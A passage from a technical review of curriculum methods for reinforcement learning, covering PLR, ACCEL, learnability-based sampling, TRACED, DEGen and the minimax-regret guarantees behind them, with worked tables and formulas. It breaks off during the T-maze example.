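The first part favours levels with high scores. The level with the highest score has rank 1, and a smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly. The second part favours levels that the student hasn't played for a long time, because their scores describe an earlier version of the student. Here c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played level i. The setting ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part.

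For example, later maze experiments used β = 0.3, ρ = 0.3 and 4,000 stored levels. With these settings, each replay has about a 61 per cent chance of picking the top-ranked level for its score and about a 6 per cent chance of picking the second-ranked one. The top level is rescored each time the student plays it, so it drops in rank once the student has learned it. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues found that PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both parts of the formula. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* still uses the same scheme to choose training levels.

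The original score is the average size of the errors in the student's value estimates during the episode. These errors are small on levels the student has mastered and on levels far beyond its abilities, because its estimates match the outcome in both cases. They are largest on levels that it solves only some of the time. PLR therefore tends to pick levels at the edge of the student's ability without any measure of difficulty.

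With 200 training levels per Procgen game, PLR's students scored on average 28 per cent higher on new levels than students that trained on the same levels in equal proportions. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The average score in BigFish rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while scores in Maze and Dodgeball hardly changed. In a grid world with locked doors and obstacles, PLR gradually moved to harder levels. Its students trained on only 6,000 levels but did better on new ones than students that sampled evenly from about 4 billion.

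### Two scores that estimate regret

A large value error can mean that the student did much better than expected or much worse. Only a better result than expected is evidence that the student could do better than it usually does. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* therefore introduced two scores that are closer to regret, and they remain the most common. Both use V(sₜ), the return the student expects from its situation at step t of an episode with T steps.

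Positive value loss measures how far the student exceeded its own expectations, and ignores the steps from which it did worse:

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 ), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Each δ is the surprise at one step, the reward received plus the change in the future reward the student expects. The inner sum adds the surprises from step t onward, and a setting λ between 0 and 1 gives later ones less weight.

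Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the student's expectations with R_max, the highest return it has ever achieved on that level:

(1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Suppose that the student's expectation stays the same throughout an episode, the only reward comes at the end, and γ and λ are both 1. The scores are then easy to work out:

| Latest episode | Expected return | Actual return | Original PLR score | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
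|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure after an earlier success | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Routine success | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure on a level never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, positive value loss drops to zero because the student failed this time, even though it has solved the level before. MaxMC is still based on the earlier success, so it depends less on the current policy. In the last row, all three scores are zero, but the student's true regret is high if the level is solvable. PAIRED's estimate has the same weakness. *PACE* (2026) calls such scores imperfect despite the methods' strong results.

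### Why training on less data can help

The same 2021 paper introduced robust PLR, in which the student learns only from replayed levels and plays new ones only so that the program can score them. Cho and colleagues note that ACCEL follows the same rule. The program stores levels in a buffer of fixed size. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level least likely to be replayed, but only if the new one has a higher score.

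Throwing away the experience from new levels seems wasteful, but the reason for doing so follows from a general scheme called dual curriculum design. The scheme splits the teacher into a generator, which makes levels, and a curator, which decides which stored levels to replay. PLR and PAIRED are both special cases:

| Method | Generator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Random | None |
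| PAIRED | Trained to maximise estimated regret | None |
| PLR | Random | Replays high-scoring levels |
| REPAIRED | PAIRED's teacher | Replays high-scoring levels |

REPAIRED is a combination that the paper also introduced, in which PAIRED's student and antagonist each have their own buffer.

In ordinary PLR, the student learns from both random and replayed levels, so it compromises between good average performance and a small maximum regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proves a limit on how much this compromise can raise the maximum regret. Let p be the share of training on levels that maximise regret, and let B⁺ and B⁻ be the highest and lowest possible returns. If training reaches equilibrium, the student's maximum regret is at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) above the smallest achievable. In a maze where returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses replayed levels, this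 limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If the student learns only from replayed levels, p is 1 and the extra regret disappears.

The proof includes an example of this conflict, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that there are two unusual levels, X and Y, and a great many ordinary ones:

| Policy | Return on X | Return on Y | Return on an ordinary level |
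|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All-rounder that leans towards X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All-rounder that leans towards Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A student that switches evenly between the two specialists averages 0.5 on X and on Y, so its largest regret is 0.5. Switching between the all-rounders instead gives 0.3 on every level and a largest regret of 0.7. If half the training uses X and Y and the other half uses random levels, the specialists earn 0.25 on average and the all-rounders earn 0.3. The student therefore learns the policy with the larger regret. Someone who expects mostly ordinary levels might well prefer that policy, so robust PLR is an improvement only by the standard of minimax regret. The proof also assumes that the curator knows the true regret, and it doesn't show that training reaches equilibrium.

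### Results on mazes and racing tracks

The researchers trained maze agents for 250 million steps with up to 25 walls per maze, and tested them on eight unfamiliar kinds of maze. They trained racing agents for 5 million steps and tested them on the 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows results averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Mazes (maximum 1) | Racing, mean return |
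|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR did best in both settings, although its students learned from only half of the steps they played. On the racing tracks, it beat domain randomisation on all 20 circuits and beat or roughly tied with PLR on each one. Its lowest return from ten attempts was also higher on many tracks. In the mazes, it did better than PLR on both spiral labyrinths but worse on the sixteen-room maze, where it scored 0.8 against PLR's 1.0. It reached 1.0 there too after twice as many steps, which gave it as many updates as PLR.

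These gains required more computing time. Training for 250 million steps took about 100 hours with either version of PLR and about 40 hours with domain randomisation, so domain randomisation could have trained for many more steps in the same time. The advantage of replay also depends on how complex the random levels are. When the researchers allowed 50 walls per maze instead of 25, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after 500 million steps. Random mazes with that many walls were already complex enough for the student to learn most of what it needed.

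### How ACCEL edits levels

PLR has to wait for a random draw to produce a useful level. This takes longer as the student improves, since fewer random levels are hard enough, and as the number of possible levels grows. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, makes new levels from ones that have already proved useful:

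1. It fills the buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms or nearly flat ground.
2. It picks a level from the buffer, and the student plays it and learns from it.
3. It copies the level and makes a few random changes. In a maze, it adds or removes walls or moves the goal. On a walker course, it raises or lowers settings such as stump height.
4. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program works out its positive value loss.
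5. If the score is high enough, the edited level goes into the buffer, where the student may later train on it and the program may edit it again.

In some rounds, ACCEL can instead draw a fresh level from the generator and score it, as robust PLR does.

ACCEL is based on the assumption that regret changes smoothly, so a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. This isn't always true in mazes, and neither is SHED's similar assumption. But ACCEL scores each edited level before storing it, so a bad edit usually wastes only the time needed to play the level once. Edits can also add useful variety. In one family of mazes, three levels looked similar from the starting point, but the student had to set off in different directions to reach the goal.

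The researchers followed one family of levels through many rounds of editing and used the levels to test versions of the student saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. All four versions could solve the level from generation 27, but only the last two did well on the one from generation 63. When the researchers extended the test to 20 families, the final student did well on nearly all the levels, including the early ones. This suggests it hadn't lost its earlier skills, though the test covered only families still in the buffer at the end.

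### What ACCEL's agents could do

After 20,000 updates, ACCEL's agents solved 90 per cent of trials on 12 kinds of test maze, compared with 71 per cent for robust PLR and 62 per cent for domain randomisation. ACCEL used about 13 per cent more simulated steps than robust PLR. Its solve rates were lower in later experiments by Chung and colleagues and by Mediratta and colleagues, so its results depend a good deal on the details of training.

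The researchers also tested the agents, which had trained only on 15 × 15 grids, on much larger mazes. On 51 × 51 mazes, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53 per cent of the time and robust PLR's 25 per cent, while agents trained by the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a strategy that works when all the walls are connected. On 101 × 101 mazes, the success rates were 8 per cent for ACCEL and 4 per cent for both robust PLR and domain randomisation.

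The researchers compared ACCEL on the walker with robust PLR and with ALP-GMM, an earlier method that favours terrain settings where the student's returns are changing fastest. They trained ten agents with each method for 50,000 updates, using only the five terrain parameters from the original POET experiments. The table gives the percentage of test courses the agents solved.

| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
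|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| Pits | 20 | 58 | 61 |
| Rough ground | 23 | 13 | 73 |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Standard hardcore course | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Extremely challenging courses | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The last row uses POET's definition, so each course had high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground. ACCEL's agents completed 12 per cent of these courses, several times the other methods' rates. Some of the 88 per cent they failed may be impossible, so it is unknown how many of those a better agent could complete.

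In a separate experiment with all eight terrain parameters, ACCEL's agents averaged a return of 236 on the hardcore course. An agent trained only on that course for a billion steps, with the same algorithm and network, reached 239. ACCEL's agents nearly matched it while also learning to handle other terrains. The small gap suggests that a better choice of levels might not raise the score on this course much further without a better learning algorithm or network.

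### Editing and easy starts

Unlike robust PLR, ACCEL edits levels and starts with easy ones. The researchers tested how much each of these changes contributed. The walker figures below are average returns over six test terrains, again from the experiment with eight parameters.

| Method | 12 mazes, % solved | Walker, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 71 | 103 |
| With editing added | 88 | 141 |
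| With editing and an easy start (ACCEL) | 90 | 203 |

In the mazes, nearly all of the improvement came from editing, while for the walker, starting with easy courses contributed more. This is probably because many random courses are so hard that the agent learns to stand still to avoid falling, as happened when Wang and colleagues tried to train directly on POET's courses.

Editing also means scoring more levels, which might have explained its benefit. To check this, the researchers replaced the edited levels with the same number of extra random ones. After 10,000 updates, agents trained this way solved 58 per cent of trials on 11 mazes, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained with random edits. Agents solved 74 per cent when a trained neural network chose the edits.

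Repeated editing can make the buffer less varied. In a small grid world with lava, the researchers compared two buffers, one with 4,000 levels and no new random levels added, and the other with 10,000 levels and new random ones added. In the smaller buffer, more of the highest-scoring levels came from ten ancestors, and the agent trained on it did worse on test levels. The researchers expect larger level spaces to need extra ways of keeping the levels varied. Starting with easy levels also isn't always possible, because in a game such as hide-and-seek, a level that is simple for the agent may be complicated to build.

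### How ACCEL compares with POET

ACCEL needs far less computation than POET. It ran on a single graphics processor, while POET used hundreds of processor cores. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL reached levels of comparable difficulty in about 2 billion simulated steps, less than 0.5 per cent of POET's total, though the paper's introduction gives the share as less than 0.05 per cent. Extremely challenging courses made up a growing share of ACCEL's buffer as training went on, although ACCEL doesn't reward novelty or use a hand-set score range.

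But the agent can't necessarily cross a hard course in the buffer. The researchers therefore tested ACCEL's agents on the terrain settings from six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved. Their average success rate was 0 to 3 per cent on five of the settings and 12 per cent on the other. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. The test was harder than the one POET's agents had faced, because each POET agent had trained on one fixed course, while ACCEL's agents met a new random course with the same settings on every attempt.

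ACCEL's success rates may also be low partly because it trains one generalist, while each POET run had a population of about 20 specialists. The comparison doesn't show how much this matters, because the researchers didn't test POET's specialists on the new random courses.

### Designing tasks and levels together

In the experiments so far, the agent always has the same task, such as reaching the goal. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) extends robust PLR and ACCEL to choose the task as well. Its method, ATLAS, pairs a grid world of rooms, doors and objects with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". ATLAS represents each instruction as a small diagram of stages, and the agent gets a reward when it completes the last stage.

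When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. Many pairs made no sense, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained by domain randomisation spent nearly all their time on impossible problems and learned to solve almost none of the test problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better because the student earned nothing on impossible pairs, so those pairs scored low. The share of solvable pairs in their buffers rose towards 100 per cent during training.

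The researchers then restricted the instructions to objects that were in the level, which made 83.4 per cent of the pairs solvable. Domain randomisation now matched the other methods, at about 92 per cent on 150 test problems designed by hand. Robust PLR and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3 per cent from the change. As with the 50-wall mazes, selecting levels helped most when random generation produced few useful ones. If a designer can easily rule out most impossible levels in advance, doing so may work as well as selection.

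With independent sampling, ACCEL learned faster than robust PLR at first and did better on the hardest problems, but the two methods had similar final results on the hand-designed set. ACCEL worked best when it could edit both the level and the task. It also needed fairly large changes. The researchers normally made 7 to 10 edits at a time, and performance fell by about 15 per cent with three edits and about 40 per cent with one. Small edits may keep a new problem's regret close to the old one's, as ACCEL assumes, but they can leave the two problems too similar for the student to learn much from the new one.

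## Do the scores pick levels an agent can still learn from?

PLR and ACCEL rank levels by scores meant to estimate regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual scores do this and found that they correlated more with the student's success rate than with its regret. As a result, students spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

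### What the usual scores select

The test used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner and sets its own forward and turning speeds, so the task is closer to real robotics than the grid mazes are. The researchers ran their best agent trained by PLR with the MaxMC score on random levels. From these they assembled 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They then ran the agent on each level again and compared the level's scores with the agent's success rate on it.

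A good estimate of regret should be highest on solvable levels that the agent rarely solves and fall as the agent's success rate rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was a little higher on levels the agent solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that many levels the agent always solved also scored high.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause. Both scores depend on the return the student expects, and a robot that can't see round corners has trouble predicting how an episode will end. Suppose it always earns a return of 1 on a level but expects only 0.6 from what it can see. Both scores then stay at about 0.4, even though its regret is zero and it has nothing left to learn there.

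The level buffers had the same problem. Averaged over training, students already solved the levels in PLR's buffers about 85 per cent of the time and those in ACCEL's about 95 per cent.

### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed ranking levels by learnability instead. If the student solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time. They took the formula from an earlier curriculum method called ProCuRL and gave three reasons for it:

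- The student needs successes to learn from, which come with probability p, and it has 1 − p left to gain. The product is a rough measure of expected improvement.
- In two simple learning settings, ProCuRL's creators proved that choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

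Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows in JaxNav:

1. It draws 5,000 random levels.
2. It runs the current student for 2,000 steps on each level, without any learning, and records the success rate.
3. It puts the 100 levels with the highest learnability in the buffer.
4. It trains the student for 50 updates on levels drawn from the buffer.
5. It throws the buffer away and returns to step 1.

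In the grid mazes, the buffer holds 1,000 levels, and half of the training uses new random levels.

Step 2 takes 10 million simulated steps, more than the 6.6 million used for training in step 4. But the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel, and runs without learning take little compute. A full SFL run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust PLR. The extra simulated steps would matter much more in a slow simulator.

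The levels SFL selected had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. The random levels SFL chose from averaged 0.01, so by this measure the usual scores did little better than random selection.

SFL's agents were more robust than those trained by domain randomisation, PLR or ACCEL, and the choice of score seems to explain much of the difference. PLR and ACCEL both did better with learnability as the score than with MaxMC, and SFL did worse when it used positive value loss.

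Leaving out the levels that the student always or never solves explains only part of learnability's benefit. The researchers tried other scores that are also zero on those levels. One that treated all other levels equally did worse than learnability, though it still beat the earlier methods in JaxNav and in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task. One that favoured levels with low success rates, as true regret does, matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-MiniGrid. One that favoured high success rates came close to learnability in XLand-MiniGrid but did much worse in JaxNav. Later work has adopted learnability, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*.

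### The failures that learnability leaves out

Take five solvable levels on which success earns 1, failure earns 0 and a perfect agent always succeeds. The regret on each is then simply 1 − p:

| Student's success rate p | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A maximum-regret teacher would start with the level that the student never solves. SFL scores that level the same as one the student has mastered, so it never selects the student's worst failures for training. The student can still learn to solve such a level by practising on others, and SFL can select it once the student occasionally succeeds. The same applies when a failure moves to levels the student used to solve. If the student loses the skill only partly, the learnability of those levels rises and SFL can find them, but if it loses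 the skill completely, their learnability falls to zero.

Rare successes are also easy to miss. If the student solves a level in 5 per cent of attempts and SFL bases its score on ten, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten fail and the level scores zero.

To test how much this matters, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure in JaxNav with 1 − p as the score, using only solvable levels. This score is close to true regret and is highest for levels the student never solves. The resulting agents did about as well as SFL's, both on their worst levels and on hand-designed ones. The researchers concluded that regret is a sound objective but is usually estimated poorly. The result also suggests that leaving out the never-solved levels did little to reduce SFL's performance in JaxNav.

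The same score did poorly when the researchers allowed unsolvable levels. The student always fails these levels, so each gets the maximum score of 1. If 2 per cent of the 5,000 random levels are unsolvable, they can fill all 100 places in the buffer. The score is therefore useful only where a program can check whether a level is solvable, which is easy for mazes but not for the walker's terrains.

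*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) introduced NCC, a method that gives every level in the buffer a probability and gradually raises it for levels with high scores. In grid mazes, agents trained by NCC with true regret as the score did much better on their worst solvable mazes than agents trained by any other method in the comparison, including SFL, which scores levels by learnability. In XLand-MiniGrid, where the researchers couldn't compute true regret, NCC beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. So learnability may be the best available score in many environments, but it can leave failures that true regret would help to remove.

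### TRACED: prediction errors and effects on other levels

TRACED, the method that Cho and colleagues introduced, keeps ACCEL's procedure but changes the score in two ways. First, it trains a separate network to predict what the student will observe after each action. It then adds the network's average error over the episode to positive value loss:

difficulty = positive value loss + α × prediction error

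Cho and colleagues argue that a student's regret depends partly on how well it can predict the results of its actions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the prediction error limits one part of the regret. One assumption is that similar situations have similar values, which often fails in mazes. Another is that the prediction error is at least proportional to the distance between the predicted and actual situations. This can't hold for the squared error they use on the walker, because squaring shrinks small errors too much (0.01 becomes 0.0001). The proof is therefore a reason to try prediction error as a score, but it doesn't guarantee the limit in these environments.

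The second addition, co-learnability, estimates whether training on one level helps with others. After the student trains on level i in round k, TRACED looks at the levels it replays in the next round and averages the fall in their difficulty:

co-learnability of i = average over replayed levels j of [difficultyⱼ(k) − difficultyⱼ(k + 1)]

For example, if the difficulty of three replayed levels changes from 0.6 to 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.3 to 0.3, the co-learnability is 0.1. If training on i made the other levels harder for the student, the value would be negative, and TRACED would be less likely to replay i. This could discourage training that fixes failures on some levels while causing them on others. But the measure is crude, because the student trains on several levels in each round and they all get the same value. It also doesn't capture harm to levels that TRACED doesn't replay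 in the next round.

TRACED ranks levels by difficulty plus β times co-learnability. After 10,000 updates, its agents solved 66 per cent of trials on 12 test mazes, while ACCEL's solved 54 per cent. ACCEL reached 60 per cent after 20,000 updates and robust PLR reached 65 per cent. TRACED's average return on six walker terrains was 90 after 10,000 updates, compared with 50 for ACCEL.

Most of the improvement in the mazes came from the prediction error, as a separate comparison with five runs per version showed:

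| Version | 12 mazes, % solved | Walker, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 49 | 50 |
| With co-learnability only | 40 | 62 |
| With prediction error only | 65 | 78 |
| With both (TRACED) | 70 | 90 |

Co-learnability on its own made the maze agents worse. The weights α and β also need tuning by hand, and raising α from 1 to 100 cut the maze result to 7 per cent.

Cho and colleagues stopped their comparison at 10,000 updates because, in one longer run of each method, the success rates of both TRACED and ACCEL went up and down after their peak. They therefore report no average results for TRACED at 20,000 updates. The comparison shows that TRACED learns faster, but not that its agents end up better. In the version of JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did about as well as SFL over three training runs, without the extra rollouts SFL uses to measure success rates.

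Unlike learnability, TRACED's score can be above zero on a level the student never solves, because the student may see things there that the network can't predict. This can also happen on impossible levels, so TRACED may train the student on them.

### DEGen: building the level as the student explores

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* returns to PAIRED's idea of a trained teacher, but makes it easier for the teacher to learn which placements matter. In its method, DEGen, the maze starts out blank, and the teacher fills in squares only as they come into the student's view:

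1. The student looks at the 5 × 5 patch in front of it.
2. The teacher decides what goes in each blank square of the patch, such as a wall, an empty space or the goal.
3. The student takes a step, which may bring new blank squares into view.
4. After the episode, the program divides the level's score among the teacher's choices according to what the student did after each one.

The teacher therefore gets a reward for each stage of the level, and it never has to place walls that the student won't see. The levels are also more varied, because they depend on where the student goes.

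The paper pairs DEGen with a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Positive value loss is high when the student does better than it expected, whereas on a hard level it usually does worse. MNA measures how far the student fell short of its most promising moment. Leaving out discounting, the estimate at step t, looking n steps ahead, is

Gₜ = max over k from 0 to n of [rewards from t to t+k, plus V(sₜ₊ₖ)] − [rewards from t to t+n, plus V(sₜ₊ₙ)]

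Suppose a student expects a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze, raises this to 0.7 when it finds a key, and then fails to reach the goal. Over the whole episode, MNA gives 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, while positive value loss is zero because the student never did better than it expected. The full score averages such estimates over different values of n and all steps.

The student may be too optimistic about an impossible level, which would make MNA high there. The program therefore sets the score to zero on any level the student has never solved, so MNA misses the same failures as learnability.

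The researchers tested the methods on eight hand-designed mazes, eight more in which the student has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and 20 puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place. The table shows the percentage of trials solved, averaged over eight runs.

| Method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL | 88 | 68 | 2 |
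| PLR with MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR with MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 96 | 93 | 49 |

The choice of score mattered most in the mazes with a key. In most random levels of this kind, the student can reach the goal without the key, so useful levels are rare. PLR with MaxMC did worse than domain randomisation in these mazes, while PLR with MNA did far better. DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. On 21 × 21 mazes with a key, its solve rate was 80 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for PLR with MNA.

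The scores ranked differently in Sokoban. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes the puzzle unsolvable. ACCEL, which could start with few boxes and add more, did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. The researchers suspect that MaxMC works better when many of the solvable random levels are already hard. Four of the 20 puzzles remained unsolved under every method and score.

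DEGen also takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. Its teacher must identify which settings produce what the student is about to see. This is simple in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or for a real robot.

### Graded rewards and chance outcomes

The learnability score only works when outcomes are either success or failure. When rewards are graded, the natural replacement is the variance of the student's returns, but Monette and colleagues found that this can be high on levels where agents do very poorly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of the returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the average return in the buffer. If the buffer's average return is 5, with a standard deviation of 2 between levels, a level with an average return of 1 gets about a seventh of the score it would get with an average of 5. Agents trained with this score beat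 the best earlier UED method in Craftax, a complex survival game. But the bell curve also lowers the ranking of levels where the student does far worse than usual, which may include its worst failures.

MaxMC has a different problem with graded rewards. It compares the best return from a whole episode with the return the student still expects at each step. A student that has already collected most of the reward expects little more, so the gap between the two returns looks like regret even if the student has played perfectly.

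When several agents share a level, its learnability depends on how one calculates p. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of cars in a traffic scenario that reach their goals. If five of ten cars always arrive and the other five never do, p is 0.5 and learnability is at its maximum. Rutherford and colleagues instead calculate p(1 − p) for each robot and add up the results, which would give zero here. The first version can therefore favor scenarios in which some cars always fail, but these can include cars whose goals are impossible to reach.

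All these scores are less reliable when a level involves chance. If a door opens at random half the time and there is no other way to the goal, even a perfect agent succeeds only half the time. Its regret is zero, but the level's learnability stays at 0.25, so SFL would keep selecting the level. MaxMC compares the student with its luckiest episode. MNA assumes the student could return to its most promising moment by repeating the same actions, which isn't true if it got there by luck. TRACED's prediction error stays high wherever events are random, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

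Exact regret avoids these errors because it compares expected returns, but it isn't always a good guide to what the student can learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a teacher can get stuck on levels whose regret no further training can reduce.

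## What does the minimax-regret guarantee promise, and when does learning stall?

If a student and a maximum-regret teacher reach equilibrium, the student's largest regret is as small as any policy can make it. Under further conditions, the student also solves every level that can be solved. When those conditions don't hold, a student can meet the minimax-regret standard exactly and still be unable to solve ordinary mazes.

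### From small regret to success on every solvable level

Dennis and colleagues prove a theorem about minimax-regret policies that holds however the student finds them. Suppose that every outcome is either a success, worth between S_min and S_max, or a failure, worth between F_min and F_max. Let C be the gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max. It has to be larger than the spread within either group:

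C > S_max − S_min and C > F_max − F_min

Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy does so too.

The proof starts with the policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret is below C on every level, because it and the best policy for that level either both succeed or both fail. A minimax-regret policy's largest regret can't be higher than that policy's, so it is also below C. Failing a solvable level would mean a regret of at least C, so a minimax-regret policy can't fail one.

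The usual maze reward doesn't meet the condition. Failing earns 0 and reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and almost 1, depending on speed, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, but the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. A policy that searches thoroughly might solve every maze but take so long on short ones that its regret there reaches 0.5. Another policy might be quick on short mazes but give up on the longest, where even a perfect agent would earn only 0.3. If its regret is below 0.3 on all other mazes, its largest regret is 0.3, so it ranks above the first policy under minimax regret. A flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal, without discounting, would avoid this problem.

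### Why an equilibrium gives minimax regret

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. PAIRED has three players: the protagonist with policy π_P, the antagonist with policy π_A, and the teacher that chooses θ. Suppose that they are in a Nash equilibrium, and that the antagonist and the teacher couldn't do better against the protagonist even by changing their strategies together. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy then satisfies

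π_P ∈ argmin over π of [ max over π_A and θ of ( U(π_A, θ) − U(π, θ) ) ]

In other words, it is a minimax-regret policy.

The proof treats the antagonist and the teacher as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. The minimax theorem then implies that, in a finite game of this kind, each side's equilibrium strategy gives it the best possible worst case. To see why, let v be the protagonist's average regret at equilibrium. The other side can't raise it, so v is also the protagonist's maximum regret across all levels. The protagonist can't lower its average regret on the levels the teacher offers, so any other policy would have a regret of at least v on one of them. Therefore, no policy has a lower maximum regret.

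The condition about the teacher and antagonist changing strategies together is necessary. Suppose that the protagonist and antagonist always stand still and the teacher always walls off the goal. Neither agent can gain by moving, because the goal is unreachable, and the teacher can't gain by opening the maze, because both agents would still fail. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the protagonist solves nothing. The teacher and antagonist could gain only if the teacher opened the maze and the antagonist walked to the goal. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is true here because both always score zero.

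*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proves a matching guarantee for robust PLR. It models the generator and the curator as two teachers that don't affect each other's rewards, so each chooses its best response to the student. In robust PLR, the student learns only from the curator's levels, so if the curator maximises true regret over the whole level space, the game is the same as one with a single regret-maximising teacher. In REPAIRED, both teachers maximise regret, so the guarantee holds however training is split between them.

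Recent papers still rely on results of this kind. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* repeats the guarantee that a student at equilibrium can solve all solvable levels if the rewards meet the condition above. *SPADE* (2026) trains a reasoning agent against a program that designs environments. The paper assumes that a single policy is optimal in every environment, and proves that the agent then has zero regret on all of them at any pure Nash equilibrium, where neither side randomises between strategies.

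### What the guarantee assumes

These results hold only if training reaches equilibrium, and none of them shows that it will. Monette and colleagues think PAIRED is unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium. They point out that the proof for PAIRED treats the student as choosing from a finite list of policies. In practice, the student and teacher are neural networks whose weights change in small steps, and the minimax theorem doesn't cover the game between those weights. Monette and colleagues do prove that a simplified version of their own method, NCC, converges, but only to a policy that small changes to its weights can't noticeably improve.

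*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that small departures from equilibrium weaken the guarantee only slightly. For example, if the student's regret on the teacher's levels is within 0.05 of the lowest possible, and the teacher's levels produce regret within 0.1 of the highest it could find, the student's largest regret is at most 0.15 above the smallest achievable. These figures are hard to check in a complex environment because doing so requires knowing the best possible return on each level.

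The guarantee also requires the teacher to measure regret correctly. If the teacher maximises an estimate of regret, the equilibrium limits only that estimate, and most estimates in use are zero on a level that the student never solves.

The guarantee covers only the levels in Θ. A student that trains on 15 × 15 mazes has no guarantee on larger ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* warns that it can be hard to choose free parameters that match the intended use. In methods that replay random levels, the curator can select only levels that the generator produces.

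Finally, the student has to be able to represent a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. It may be unable to do so if its memory or network is too small, or if it sees too little of the level. The theorem about success then no longer applies, and reducing regret on one level can increase it on another.

In such cases, the largest regret is a poor measure of how many levels the student fails. Suppose there are 1,000 levels, each worth 1 for success and 0 for failure. One policy always fails a single level and always solves the rest, so its largest regret is 1. Another succeeds a tenth of the time on every level, so its largest regret is 0.9. The second policy is better under minimax regret, although it fails 900 times as often on average. If no policy can get the largest regret below 1, then a policy that always fails one level ties with a policy that always fails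 all 1,000.

### How learning stalls: the T-maze example

Beukman and colleagues show how such ties can stop useful learning. In their example, some levels are T-mazes, where the student has to turn left or right to reach a goal it can't see. The correct turn earns +1 and the wrong turn −1. A T-maze with the goal on the left looks identical to one with the goal on the right, so no policy can always turn correctly in both.

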